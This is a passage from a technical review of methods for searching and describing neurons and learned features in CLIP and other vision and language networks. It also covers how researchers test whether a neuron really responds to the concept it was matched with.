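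The NeuronClassifier method requires no training and first labels all the neurons using a list of 30,427 words. To find a rug, it selects the neuron labelled "rug" with the highest similarity score. It then shows the network four pictures, one of which contains a rug, and chooses the picture that activates this neuron most. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Using CVCL's neurons, the method was right in 76.8% of trials for objects outside CVCL's vocabulary and 79.5% for objects within it. For objects within the vocabulary, comparing the pictures with the word through CVCL's own text encoder was right in 36.2% of trials.

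CVCL was trained on some text, so DINO-S, a model trained on the same child's video with no language, is a better test of text search in networks that never saw text. Its neurons scored 77.5% and 78.0% on the two groups of objects. The language in CVCL's training seems to have made little difference to what this search could find.

These accuracies have limitations. CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label, however poor the match, and even a copy of CVCL with random weights had neurons labelled with about 28% of the object classes. The trained CVCL had neurons for slightly under half of the classes, and the accuracies don't cover the rest. Ke and colleagues also included the test collection in their probing images, so they chose neurons partly by their responses to the test images. The random network, which they included as a lower bound, had the same advantage, so the gap between the two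 networks is a better guide than the raw accuracy.

### One embedding for each neuron

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) presented SemanticLens in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. To make neurons searchable, it gives each one a position in CLIP's embedding space, so that a user can find a neuron in the same way as they would find an image with a search engine.

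The method starts from a neuron's dataset examples. Since a neuron may respond to only a small part of a picture, SemanticLens traces the activation back to the pixels and crops away the parts whose contribution is below 1% of the highest. An interpreter $\mathcal{F}$, such as CLIP's image encoder, embeds each crop, and the mean of these embeddings represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x),$$

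where $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that differ from crop to crop. In experiments with ImageNet, the mean had settled down by about 30 examples.

To search, one embeds the query and picks the neuron that maximises

$$s(\vartheta_{\text{query}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\text{null}}, \vartheta_k),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. For a text query, the "null" embedding is that of the empty template, for instance "a photo of a" with nothing after it. Some neurons lie close to any caption about a photograph, and subtracting the null similarity removes that advantage. Hough and colleagues subtracted the activations for "eeeeee" for much the same reason when they searched with pictures of words. The query can also be an image, since the interpreter embeds images in the same space.

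Dreyer and colleagues tried this on ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, with Mobile-CLIP, a small version of CLIP, as interpreter. The two neurons closest to "person" were neuron 1216, which responds to hijabs, and neuron 1454, which responds to people with dark skin. They then found that the network uses neuron 1454 when it classifies pictures as "steel drum". This is useful for checking a model for bias, because a general query returned specific neurons.

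A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. Researchers had come across such neurons before, but more or less by chance. A search for "bioluminescence" also found a match, but searches for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford did not.

SemanticLens can report a missing concept because it compares each neuron's similarity to the concept with its similarity to an empty text. If the empty text fits at least as well, the neuron doesn't get the label. A ranking alone has no such threshold. Dreyer and colleagues interpret the missing breeds as gaps in the network's knowledge that more training data might fill. That is plausible, but Mobile-CLIP may instead be bad at telling the breeds apart in small crops, or the network may represent a breed with several neurons. The search alone can't show which explanation is right.

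Neurons that match nothing on a list of concepts can be just as informative. When Dreyer and colleagues examined how ResNet50v2 recognises an ox, some of the neurons involved matched none of the listed concepts better than they matched the empty text. By inspecting the examples by hand, they found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which all tend to appear in the training pictures of oxen. Someone checking an ox classifier would be unlikely to search for "palm tree".

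### Describing every neuron and searching the descriptions

If every neuron had a written description, finding one would be an ordinary text search. MILAN, by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, produces such descriptions. Its designers showed people the 15 top images for each of some 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each neuron. From their answers, MILAN learned one model of how likely a description $d$ is for a given set of regions $E$, and another of how likely $d$ is for any neuron at all. For a new neuron, it chooses the description that maximises

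$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

CLIP-Dissect uses the same kind of formula but takes its probabilities from CLIP, so it needs no human descriptions. But MILAN can write phrases, which helps with neurons that no single word on a list would describe. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on the second term, to 0.2, because at full strength the term penalises every common word, including "the", and the sentences become incoherent.

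Researchers searched the descriptions for neurons that respond to faces, and found some even in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces. They also searched for neurons that respond to text in a classifier that had learned to rely on words in its training images. Deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust.

MILAN does less well on networks and subjects unlike those it learned from. For example, it called brass instruments noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating neuron descriptions, gives dependence on a hand-annotated dataset as MILAN's main limitation. The annotations are also noisy. In *Describe-and-Dissect*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared several methods' labels with the human descriptions and found that labelling every neuron "depictions" would have scored better than all of the methods.

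Describe-and-Dissect uses existing general-purpose models and trains nothing. It adds crops of the most active regions to the probing images, and an image-captioning model called BLIP writes a caption for each of the neuron's top images. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then draws ten new pictures for each candidate, and the network under study processes all 50. The method selects a description based on how strongly its pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original top images. This last step can catch accidental associations. For example, if a neuron's top images show Spider-Man in front of skyscrapers, new pictures of skyscrapers alone will show whether the neuron responds to buildings.

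Bai and colleagues also tested the descriptions as a search index. They described all the neurons in the last block of an ImageNet ResNet-50, then looked for detectors of the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. For each class name, they took the neuron whose description was closest to it in a text embedding space and used that neuron's average activation to pick out images of the class. They scored each neuron by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random image of the class activates it more than a random image of something else. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

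| Descriptions from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.5906 | 0.6514 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7036 | 0.7396 |

The improvement over MILAN is clear, and an AUC of about 0.7 is well above chance, but a neuron with that score would still make a poor classifier. A low AUC can mean that the search missed a good neuron or that the layer had none, and the comparison doesn't show which. Some CIFAR classes also overlap with ImageNet categories, so not all of them were new to the network.

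### Agents that experiment on a neuron

MAIA, introduced in 2024, uses a language model agent that can look at images and write code to run experiments, so it can go beyond summarising the images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron seems to respond to red cars, for example, the agent can generate an image of a blue car or a red chair and check the activation.

This is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a comparison of methods for describing neurons, reports costs of about $65 for 100 neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons in a vision transformer, another type of image network. About 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons got no description on the first run and had to be rerun. The researchers used GPT-4o for these runs, after open models failed to produce working code or lost track of the images in long prompts.

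*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects the few dozen features that a particular task needs before an agent names them. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The researchers still recommend that a person check the names, which is realistic for a few dozen features but not for thousands. This approach makes sense for explaining one classifier, but it is less help with an open-ended search, because a feature left out of the selection has no name to search for.

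*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, also from 2026, uses only one call to a language model to describe a feature from up to five of its top examples. The model then has to tell other examples of the feature from random ones using only the description. In early results, adding heatmaps that show where the network attends typically raised the score on this test, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. Storing the score with each description would let a search ignore the least reliable descriptions.

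Researchers do the same with language models, using passages of text in place of images. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the practice to a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more out of a maximum of 1, so an index can cover a whole network and still be mostly unreliable. Feldhus and Kopf add that these descriptions tend to be too broad and change with the wording of the prompt. Much of the later work describes features from sparse autoencoders instead, because so many neurons are polysemantic.

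### Cost, probing images and vocabulary

All these methods do most of their computation in advance, so each query needs little more. They differ in what they store for each neuron, which determines what a search can find.

| | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for each neuron | Activation on every probing image | One average embedding | A phrase or sentence |
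| Work for a new query | Score the images for the new concept, then compare with every neuron | Compare one embedding with every neuron | Compare the query with every description |
| Main risk for a search | CLIP misjudges the images | The average hides a minority of the examples | The description omits what the query asks for |

Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. SemanticLens crops and embeds about 30 examples per neuron, or some 61,000 crops for the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's last block. For the same neurons, Describe-and-Dissect would draw about 102,000 pictures, and MAIA would cost around $1,300 at the rate above. It makes sense to search first with one of the methods that need less computation,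 and to use MAIA only on the few neurons that the search returns.

Every method depends on the probing images, some more than others. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the output neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50, with the CIFAR-100 training images as probing images. Those images include no dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This can work because CLIP gives every picture some similarity to "heron", and the pictures with the highest similarity may also be the ones that activate a heron neuron most. A captioning model given the same pictures would presumably describe the dolphins and dinosaurs. But accuracy over all the output neurons was only 46.2% with CIFAR-100 images, compared with 95.0% with ImageNet images.

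The list of concepts matters more for labelling than for searching. A neuron can only get a label that is on the list, so the labels came closer to the true category names when Oikarinen and Weng expanded the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words. Someone searching supplies the word themselves. A search can still fail if the interpreter handles the subject poorly. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP may not be good enough for networks trained on specialised material such as astronomical images. A specialised interpreter may help, and Dreyer and colleagues included one for skin lesions, WhyLesionCLIP, among their interpreters.

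Written descriptions add a vocabulary problem because a model generates them before anyone searches, so their wording may not match the query. An exact search for "automobile" would miss a neuron described as responding to cars. Bai and colleagues avoid this by comparing embeddings of the texts, but that doesn't help if the description is too general. A neuron for one breed of dog may be described only as "animals", and a search for the breed is unlikely to find it.

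### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for all these methods, most visibly for an average embedding. Consider a neuron whose 30 top examples are 15 cats and 15 cars. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the cats share one embedding of length one, all the cars share another, and the two are at right angles. The average then has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A neuron that responds only to cats would have a cosine of 1 with "cat" and rank well above the mixed neuron in a search for that word. If there are 24 cats and 6 cars, the cosine with "car" drops to 0.24, and a search for "car" will probably miss the neuron. With an even split, the average could also lie very close to "a cat in a car", although none of the examples shows one.

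Dreyer and colleagues detect polysemantic neurons by dividing each neuron's embedded examples into two clusters and measuring how much the clusters differ in direction. They found several in VGG-16, an older image classifier, and say that such neurons generally align less well with the expected concepts. Their search still uses a single average embedding for each neuron. Storing one embedding per cluster would be a natural improvement, since a query for "car" could then match the car cluster alone.

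CLIP-Dissect multiplies probabilities over the images instead of averaging the images, but this also penalises a neuron that responds to several things. If half of the neuron's hundred top images show cars and half show cats, each car image can shrink the score for "cat" by a factor of 33 to 500, and each cat image can do the same to the score for "car". The neuron may then rank low for both.

A written description can name two concepts, but MILAN's description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes missed the cupcakes. The reviewed version of the Describe-and-Dissect paper, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), reports that the method can put several concepts in one label or give a polysemantic neuron several labels. But it can only describe what appears in the top images, those that activate the neuron most. If cats activate a neuron slightly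 more than cars do and the probing set has plenty of cats, the top images may all show cats, and no way of processing them will reveal the cars.

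## Can the search reach neurons in earlier layers and concepts that no single neuron holds?

The ranking by $W x_{\text{text}}$ covers only the last convolutional layer of CLIP, because $W$ contains only the weights between that layer and the embedding. It also assumes that some neuron stands for the concept. OpenAI gave a counterexample when it announced the CLIP findings. Its researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in their personal photos, and sometimes even a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represents it as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

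Like San Francisco, the vast majority of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, only a combination of neurons, according to Goh and colleagues.

Searching an earlier layer requires knowing how its neurons affect the embedding after the later layers have processed their output. If no single neuron represents a concept, we have to search over something other than neurons to find it.

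### Following a neuron through later attention layers

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies the CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps one vector for each patch, plus an extra vector, the class token, from which it computes the final embedding. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between the vectors, and an MLP, which processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors, so each vector is a running total. The neurons are in the MLPs. If neuron $n$ of layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}$ at position $i$, it adds $p_i^{l,n} w^{l,n}$ to the vector there, where $w^{l,n}$ is the neuron's fixed list of output weights.

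The simplest way to measure a neuron's effect is to take what it adds to the class token and convert that into the embedding space. In CLIP this direct effect is nearly the same for every image, so it reveals little. Another way is to replace the neuron's activation with its average and see how the embedding changes. This measures the neuron's effect through every route to the output, but later parts of the network often compensate for the replacement, so the change can look misleadingly small.

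Gandelsman and colleagues instead measure the second-order effect, which is what reaches the embedding by going from the neuron through one later attention head and then straight to the output:

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \bigl(p_i^{l,n}(I)\, a_i^{l',h}(I)\bigr)\bigl(P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}\bigr).$$

Here $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l'$ gives to position $i$ when it updates the class token, $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ is the matrix that this head applies, and $P$ is the final projection into the embedding space. The left bracket depends on the image $I$. The right bracket contains only weights and plays the same role as a neuron's row of $W$ in the 2021 method, except that a neuron now has a separate output direction for every later head.

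To see how much these effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images, for all the neurons in a layer at once. In ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers, ImageNet accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10, falling to 29.6% for layer 9. When they averaged out that layer's total effects instead, accuracy fell to 52.3%. They attribute the smaller drop to later layers compensating. The method therefore reaches further back than the 2021 one, but not to the early layers, whose neurons have little second-order effect. In the larger ViT-L-14, the drop was smaller and spread over more layers.

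Each neuron matters for very few pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a neuron's effect with its average on all but the 2% or so of images where it was largest, and accuracy barely changed. A method that relies on 5,000 probing images may therefore have only about 100 that show what a given neuron does.

### From a direction to a set of texts

One direction was nearly enough to describe how each neuron pushes the embedding, even though with so many heads the direction could have differed for every image. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images on which it had the largest effects and computed the first principal component of those effects, the direction along which they vary most. When they restricted every neuron in a layer to its own direction, accuracy barely fell. The component explained only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9, so the remaining half or so seems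 to matter little for telling ImageNet categories apart, though it might matter more for another task.

The direction, $r_n^l$, lies in the space that CLIP's image and text encoders share, so Gandelsman and colleagues could write it as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j).$$

An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts $t_j$ from a large pool. It picks the text that best fits the direction, then the text that best fits what is left over, and repeats this until it has a set number of texts. After every pick it recalculates the weights $\gamma_j$, which can be negative. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT.

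For one neuron in layer 9, the top four words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The pictures on which this second neuron had the largest effect included both boats and cars. Listing several words has an advantage over giving each neuron a single label or one average embedding, because someone looking for yachts and someone looking for convertibles could both find the neuron.

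But four words leave out most of the direction. Accuracy only approached its original level with 128 texts per neuron. That many vectors, chosen from a pool of 30,000, could fit a fair part of almost any direction in a space of 512 dimensions, so the words further down the list deserve little trust. (Gandelsman and colleagues also used the unrelated concepts that share a neuron to generate pictures that CLIP misclassifies.)

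To search for a concept $c$, they ranked neurons by $|r_n^l \cdot M_{\text{text}}(c)|$. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that pushes the embedding away from the concept ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards it. They tested the ranking on segmentation, separating the main object in an ImageNet picture from its background. For each class name, they took the 200 highest-ranked neurons in layers 8 to 10, averaged their activations at each patch, and marked every patch with an average above a threshold as part of the object.

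This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, and the predicted and true regions overlapped by 59.0% on average. TextSpan, an earlier method of Gandelsman's that uses the direct effects of attention heads, reached 76.5% and 58.1%. Using the model's attention weights alone gave 69.6% and 49.8%. The gain over TextSpan is small, but the neurons covered more of each object, while TextSpan tended to highlight a few distinctive parts. The result shows that the ranking selects useful neurons as a group, but not that the top-ranked neuron is right, because averaging over 200 neurons hides individual errors.

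Unlike $W x_{\text{text}}$, this search needs images, since the directions come from a neuron's measured effects. A researcher has to collect those effects only once for each model, and new queries then take as little compute as before. The formula leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend or on the activations of other neurons.

### Splitting a neuron by attention head

The same approach does not work for the earlier layers of RN50x4 and the other convolutional CLIP models. In those networks, each block adds its result to the running total and then sets negative values to zero, so the embedding is not a sum of the layers' contributions. Bu and Gandelsman therefore stayed with the last layer, as Goh and colleagues had. They treated each pairing of a neuron with one of RN50x16's 48 attention heads as a separate unit because a pair, unlike a whole neuron, has a single output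 direction.

With 3,072 neurons, there are about 147,000 pairs to search, but most contribute very little. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the 20% of pairs with the largest contributions and replaced the rest with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell by only about five points. Accuracy was nearly 38 points higher when they kept the top 10% of pairs than when they kept the top 10% of whole neurons.

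Pairs can also be easier to find by text than whole neurons. Neuron 2384 responds to pictures of routers, but the leading words in its decomposition are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". When it is paired with head 35, the leading word is "routers", with twice the weight of any word for the whole neuron. A search for "router" would be much more likely to find the pair than the neuron.

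The pair for butterflies on clothing is less encouraging. It matches "butterfly" much better than "butterfly clothing", and its decomposition doesn't include clothing either. The leading words are "butterfly", "roses" with a negative weight, and "grizzlies". This is probably because the direction captures only what the pair does to the embedding, which is to push it towards "butterfly". The pair does this mainly for clothes because of which neurons are active and where the head attends, and both belong to the image-dependent part of the formula. If so, the problem affects every search that compares a query with output weights, including $W x_{\text{text}}$, because two neurons that push towards the same word for different kinds of picture would get the same score.

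Finer concepts like these seem to be common, though the sample is small. Bu and Gandelsman picked six neurons at random from thirty whose directions matched an English word well, and found several sub-concepts in each.

They also used the pairs to outline objects in PASCAL Context, where a picture can contain many classes. The average overlap was 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP on the same model. A recent method for vision transformers, SC-CLIP, reaches 40.1%. Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by their similarity to each class name, and the best result used the top 20,000. The top 100 gave an overlap of only 20.0%, although they had expected a short list to work best because similarity drops quickly down the ranking. CLIP's information about where a class is in the picture is evidently spread over far more units than the few that match its name well.

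A short list did work for a simpler task. Bu and Gandelsman tracked the contributions of the top five pairs for "yellow" and for "convertible" across photographs of cars from different model years. The contributions correlated with the presence of these attributes at 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

### Searching learned features instead of neurons

None of this helps with San Francisco if the city is a combination of neurons. What is needed is a list of directions that includes such combinations, and a sparse autoencoder learns one from data. It rewrites a vector $x$ from the network as

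$$x \approx b + \sum_{i} a_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $a_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given image. There are many more features than numbers in $x$, so concepts that share neurons can get separate features.

Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. One common design penalises the total activation, but this makes all the activations too small. Another keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, so a simple image gets as many features as a complicated one. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with several values of $k$ at once. It reconstructs each embedding from its 64 strongest features, then from larger and larger sets, up to all of them, and training minimises the weighted sum of the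 errors. The strongest features must therefore give a rough version of the image, and the others add detail.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the final embeddings of ViT-L/14, which have 768 numbers, and gave it 6,144 features. Because these embeddings are already in the shared space, we can compare a feature's direction directly with the embedding of a word. This is the closest equivalent of ranking neurons by $W x_{\text{text}}$. Once the autoencoder is trained, a query again needs no images. Feature 3552 has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with "smile", and both the pictures and the captions that activate it most involve smiling. They also found features for light in darkness, groups of three, and Germany.

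Every feature has a closest word, however bad the match, so they accepted a name only if its similarity exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice that of the second-best word. Each feature could keep only one name. Only 140 features passed. Sparser autoencoders had up to 238 named features, but the one with the most lost 17% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with under 1% for the hierarchical one. The conditions are also somewhat arbitrary in their strictness. When the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", it is hard for any colour feature to have one word twice as similar as the next. The cut-off of 0.42 also only makes sense for one way of preparing the word embeddings. Subtracting the autoencoder's learned offset $b$ first lowers even the best similarities to around 0.2, although more than 95% of the words keep the same best feature.

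Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, label features from the images that activate them. They use the SemanticLens score, which measures how similar the average embedding of those images is to each label, then subtracts its similarity to an empty prompt. This works for features from any layer because their directions don't have to lie in the shared space. It should also do better on a case like "butterfly clothing", because it starts from what activates a feature.

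Dreyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 30,000 features on the class token after the last transformer block. In ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the features were active on at least 20 images. When labelled with category names from the larger ImageNet-21k, these features received 5,363 different names, while the principal components of the same class-token vectors received fewer than 500. Part of that gap arises because a vector of 1,024 numbers has at most 1,024 principal components. Even so, a search can find many more specific concepts among the features.

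However, most of the features were hard to interpret because their top images had little in common. Features that activated more strongly tended to have clearer themes (the correlation was 0.75). Some features had a clear theme that no label fitted, such as clip art, scenes from computer games, or US states.

Ambiguous words also cause problems for the search. Dreyer and colleagues looked for features that contributed unusually strongly when CLIP confidently gave a picture the wrong label, and found over 220 such cases. Some came from words with two meanings, some from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and others from writing in the picture or accidental associations. A search that uses the same text embeddings will have the same problems.

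Searching over features removes the requirement that a concept have its own neuron, and it reduces the mixing of unrelated concepts. However, it requires training an autoencoder first for each model and each layer. The training is manageable, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did theirs on a single graphics processor, but the resulting list of features depends on the training images, the number of features and the sparsity. If a search for San Francisco fails in one autoencoder, a larger one might still have the feature. The features that Zaigrajew and colleagues name for countries don't show whether autoencoders capture places that lack their own neuron, since Goh and colleagues had already found neurons for regions of that size.

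### Features that favour images or text

Some features may be out of reach of any text query because they stand for things that captions rarely express. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured this with a modality dominance score. They passed $m$ matching pairs of images and captions through CLIP and, in one version, through an autoencoder trained on both kinds of embedding. For feature $k$, the score is

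$$R(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{z^{\text{image}}_{ik}}{z^{\text{image}}_{ik} + z^{\text{text}}_{ik}},$$

where $z^{\text{image}}_{ik}$ and $z^{\text{text}}_{ik}$ are the feature's activations on the image and the caption of pair $i$. A score near 1 means that almost all the activation comes from images, and a score near 0 that it comes from captions. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise.

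One image-dominant feature responds to repeated patterns in many shapes and colours. The captions that activate it include one about a seamless flower pattern, but also one about a new showroom. A text-dominant feature responds to strong emotion in captions, such as "most terrifying thing I have ever seen", and the pictures that activate it have no obvious common subject. One cross-modal feature responds to outdoor scenery, which is equally recognisable in its pictures and captions. Text search should work best for features like this one. Searching with an example image is probably more reliable for features like the one for repeated patterns.

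Yan and colleagues' definition of "cross-modal" nearly guarantees that most features will qualify. It covers features within one standard deviation of the average, and about 68% of values in a bell-shaped distribution fall in that range, wherever the average is. The shape of the distribution is more informative. In the original CLIP, most features lean towards text and a long tail leans towards images, while the autoencoder's features are more evenly balanced. The group names are also based on only two examples from each group. Removing the image-dominant features from pictures of people had a small effect in the expected direction. The average probability of the original gender label dropped from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.815 after removing random features.

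### Reading words from the neurons of a text-only model

All these searches use CLIP's shared space. A language model gives another way to link neurons to words, because it outputs a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) applied this to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. In the system they studied, BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, turns a picture into 196 vectors. One linear layer, trained on captioned images, converts these into inputs for GPT-J, which then writes a caption. GPT-J's weights never change.

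Each neuron in GPT-J adds its output weights to the running total, as in a vision transformer. Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied those weights by the matrix that GPT-J uses to turn its final vector into word scores, to find the ten words that each neuron promotes most. Unit 2019 in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", and it is active on the parts of pictures that show horses. The researchers call such neurons multimodal because they connect image content with related words. The 2021 article uses the term differently, for neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and writing within images.

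For each picture, Schwettmann and colleagues used gradients to find the 100 neurons that contributed most to the first noun of the caption, then read those neurons' words. About half of the neurons gave mostly real English words. On CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image according to CLIP, the best words for each picture scored 23.43 on average, close to the 23.62 of GPT-J's full captions. Pairing the neurons' words with pictures at random gave 21.74. One could also use the same multiplication to rank all the neurons by how strongly they promote a given word, such as "horse", without pictures or CLIP.

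The vectors that enter GPT-J can't be read in this way. Their nearest words fitted the picture no better than the nearest words of random vectors (19.17 compared with 19.22). The connection between image content and words must therefore form inside the language model. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of its 28 layers.

Reading words from such early neurons is a strong simplification, because it leaves out everything later layers do, including the attention that carries information from the picture to the caption. Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by switching them off. Removing 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, a little over 1% of the total, lowered the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average, while removing as many random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. This confirms that the caption depends on the neurons selected by gradient.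 It is weaker evidence that the words read from those neurons are right, because the experimenters chose the neurons by their contribution to the noun and not by what their weights promote.

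## How is it tested whether a neuron really responds to the concept it was matched with?

The best match from a text search can still be a poor one. Researchers check the match by showing the network new images, or by changing the neuron and measuring how the output changes. The statement "this neuron responds to spiders" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

### Recall, precision and causal role

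Recall is the share of spider images that activate the neuron. Precision is the share of spider images among all the images that activate it. The causal role is what the neuron contributes to the network's output when the picture contains a spider.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we show a classifier 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a spider, and it names the spider correctly in 80 of those 100. We count the images that activate each of three neurons, then switch off one neuron at a time and count again how many spiders the classifier names correctly.

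| Neuron | Spider images that activate it | Other images that activate it | Recall | Precision | Correct answers with the neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 810 of 9,900 | 90% | 10% | 60 |
| B | 20 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 20% | 100% | 74 |
| C | 90 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 90% | 90% | 80 |

Three neurons could each be matched with "spider" and respond to different things. Neuron A might respond to small animals in general. The classifier needs it to recognise spiders, but nine in ten of the images that activate it show something else. Neuron B might respond to only one species of spider. Neuron C might seem to respond to all spiders and nothing else, but the classifier's output doesn't change when we switch it off, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

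Looking at a neuron's dataset examples tests only precision, and only for the images that activate it most. Neuron B's examples would all be spiders, and they would not show that 80 other spider images leave it inactive.

### Testing a description with generated images

*CoSy* tests a description on newly generated pictures, much as Describe-and-Dissect does when it chooses between candidates. Stable Diffusion XL draws the pictures, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. Write $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the neuron's activations on the generated images and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for those on the control images. Two measures compare them:

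$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}.$$

The AUC works as in Bai and colleagues' search test, with the generated images as the positive examples. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the neuron's average activation on the generated images minus its average on the control images, divided by the standard deviation $s_a$ of the control activations.

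The framework was first tested on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the right label is known. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The framework was then used to compare three methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six models. INVERT, which picks the dataset label with the highest AUC for a neuron, had the best or joint best AUC in five models, and CLIP-Dissect had the best MAD in five. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, which is close to chance.

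INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels using one of the measures used to judge them. MILAN is at a disadvantage because it produces descriptions that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" and "nothing". In a separate comparison of layers in a ResNet-18, every method generally scored lower in the earlier layers.

The AUC is also a poor measure of precision when a concept is rare. If we treat the three invented neurons as either on or off and count ties as half, neuron A has an AUC of 0.91 and neuron C has 0.95. The scores are almost the same, although one neuron has a precision of 10% and the other 90%.

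### The same idea applied to monkey neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested verbal descriptions of neurons in the macaque visual cortex in much the same way. They covered 438 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and 205 in V4, a mid-level area. They ran the tests on digital twins of the neurons rather than on the neurons themselves. These twins are networks fitted to recordings from monkeys looking at natural images, and they predict how each neuron would respond to a new picture.

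For each neuron, the twin processed 1.2 million ImageNet images. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also processes images, captioned the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and condensed the captions into a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to most strongly. One hypothesis described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. An image generator then made new images from the hypothesis, and a program rotated, scaled and shifted each one to find the version with the highest predicted response.

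For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best of these pictures scored above the 95th percentile of the neuron's predicted responses to natural images. Random images adjusted in the same way reached that level for only 8.8% of the neurons. The adjustments alone can't explain this difference, so the descriptions contain information about what activates the modelled neurons.

But a neuron counts as a success if even one picture works, so the figure gives little evidence of recall (whether the neuron responds to most images that fit the description) and none of precision. The twin also both selected the original images and scored the new ones, so any mistake it makes about the real neuron could affect both steps, and only a recording from the animal would rule that out.

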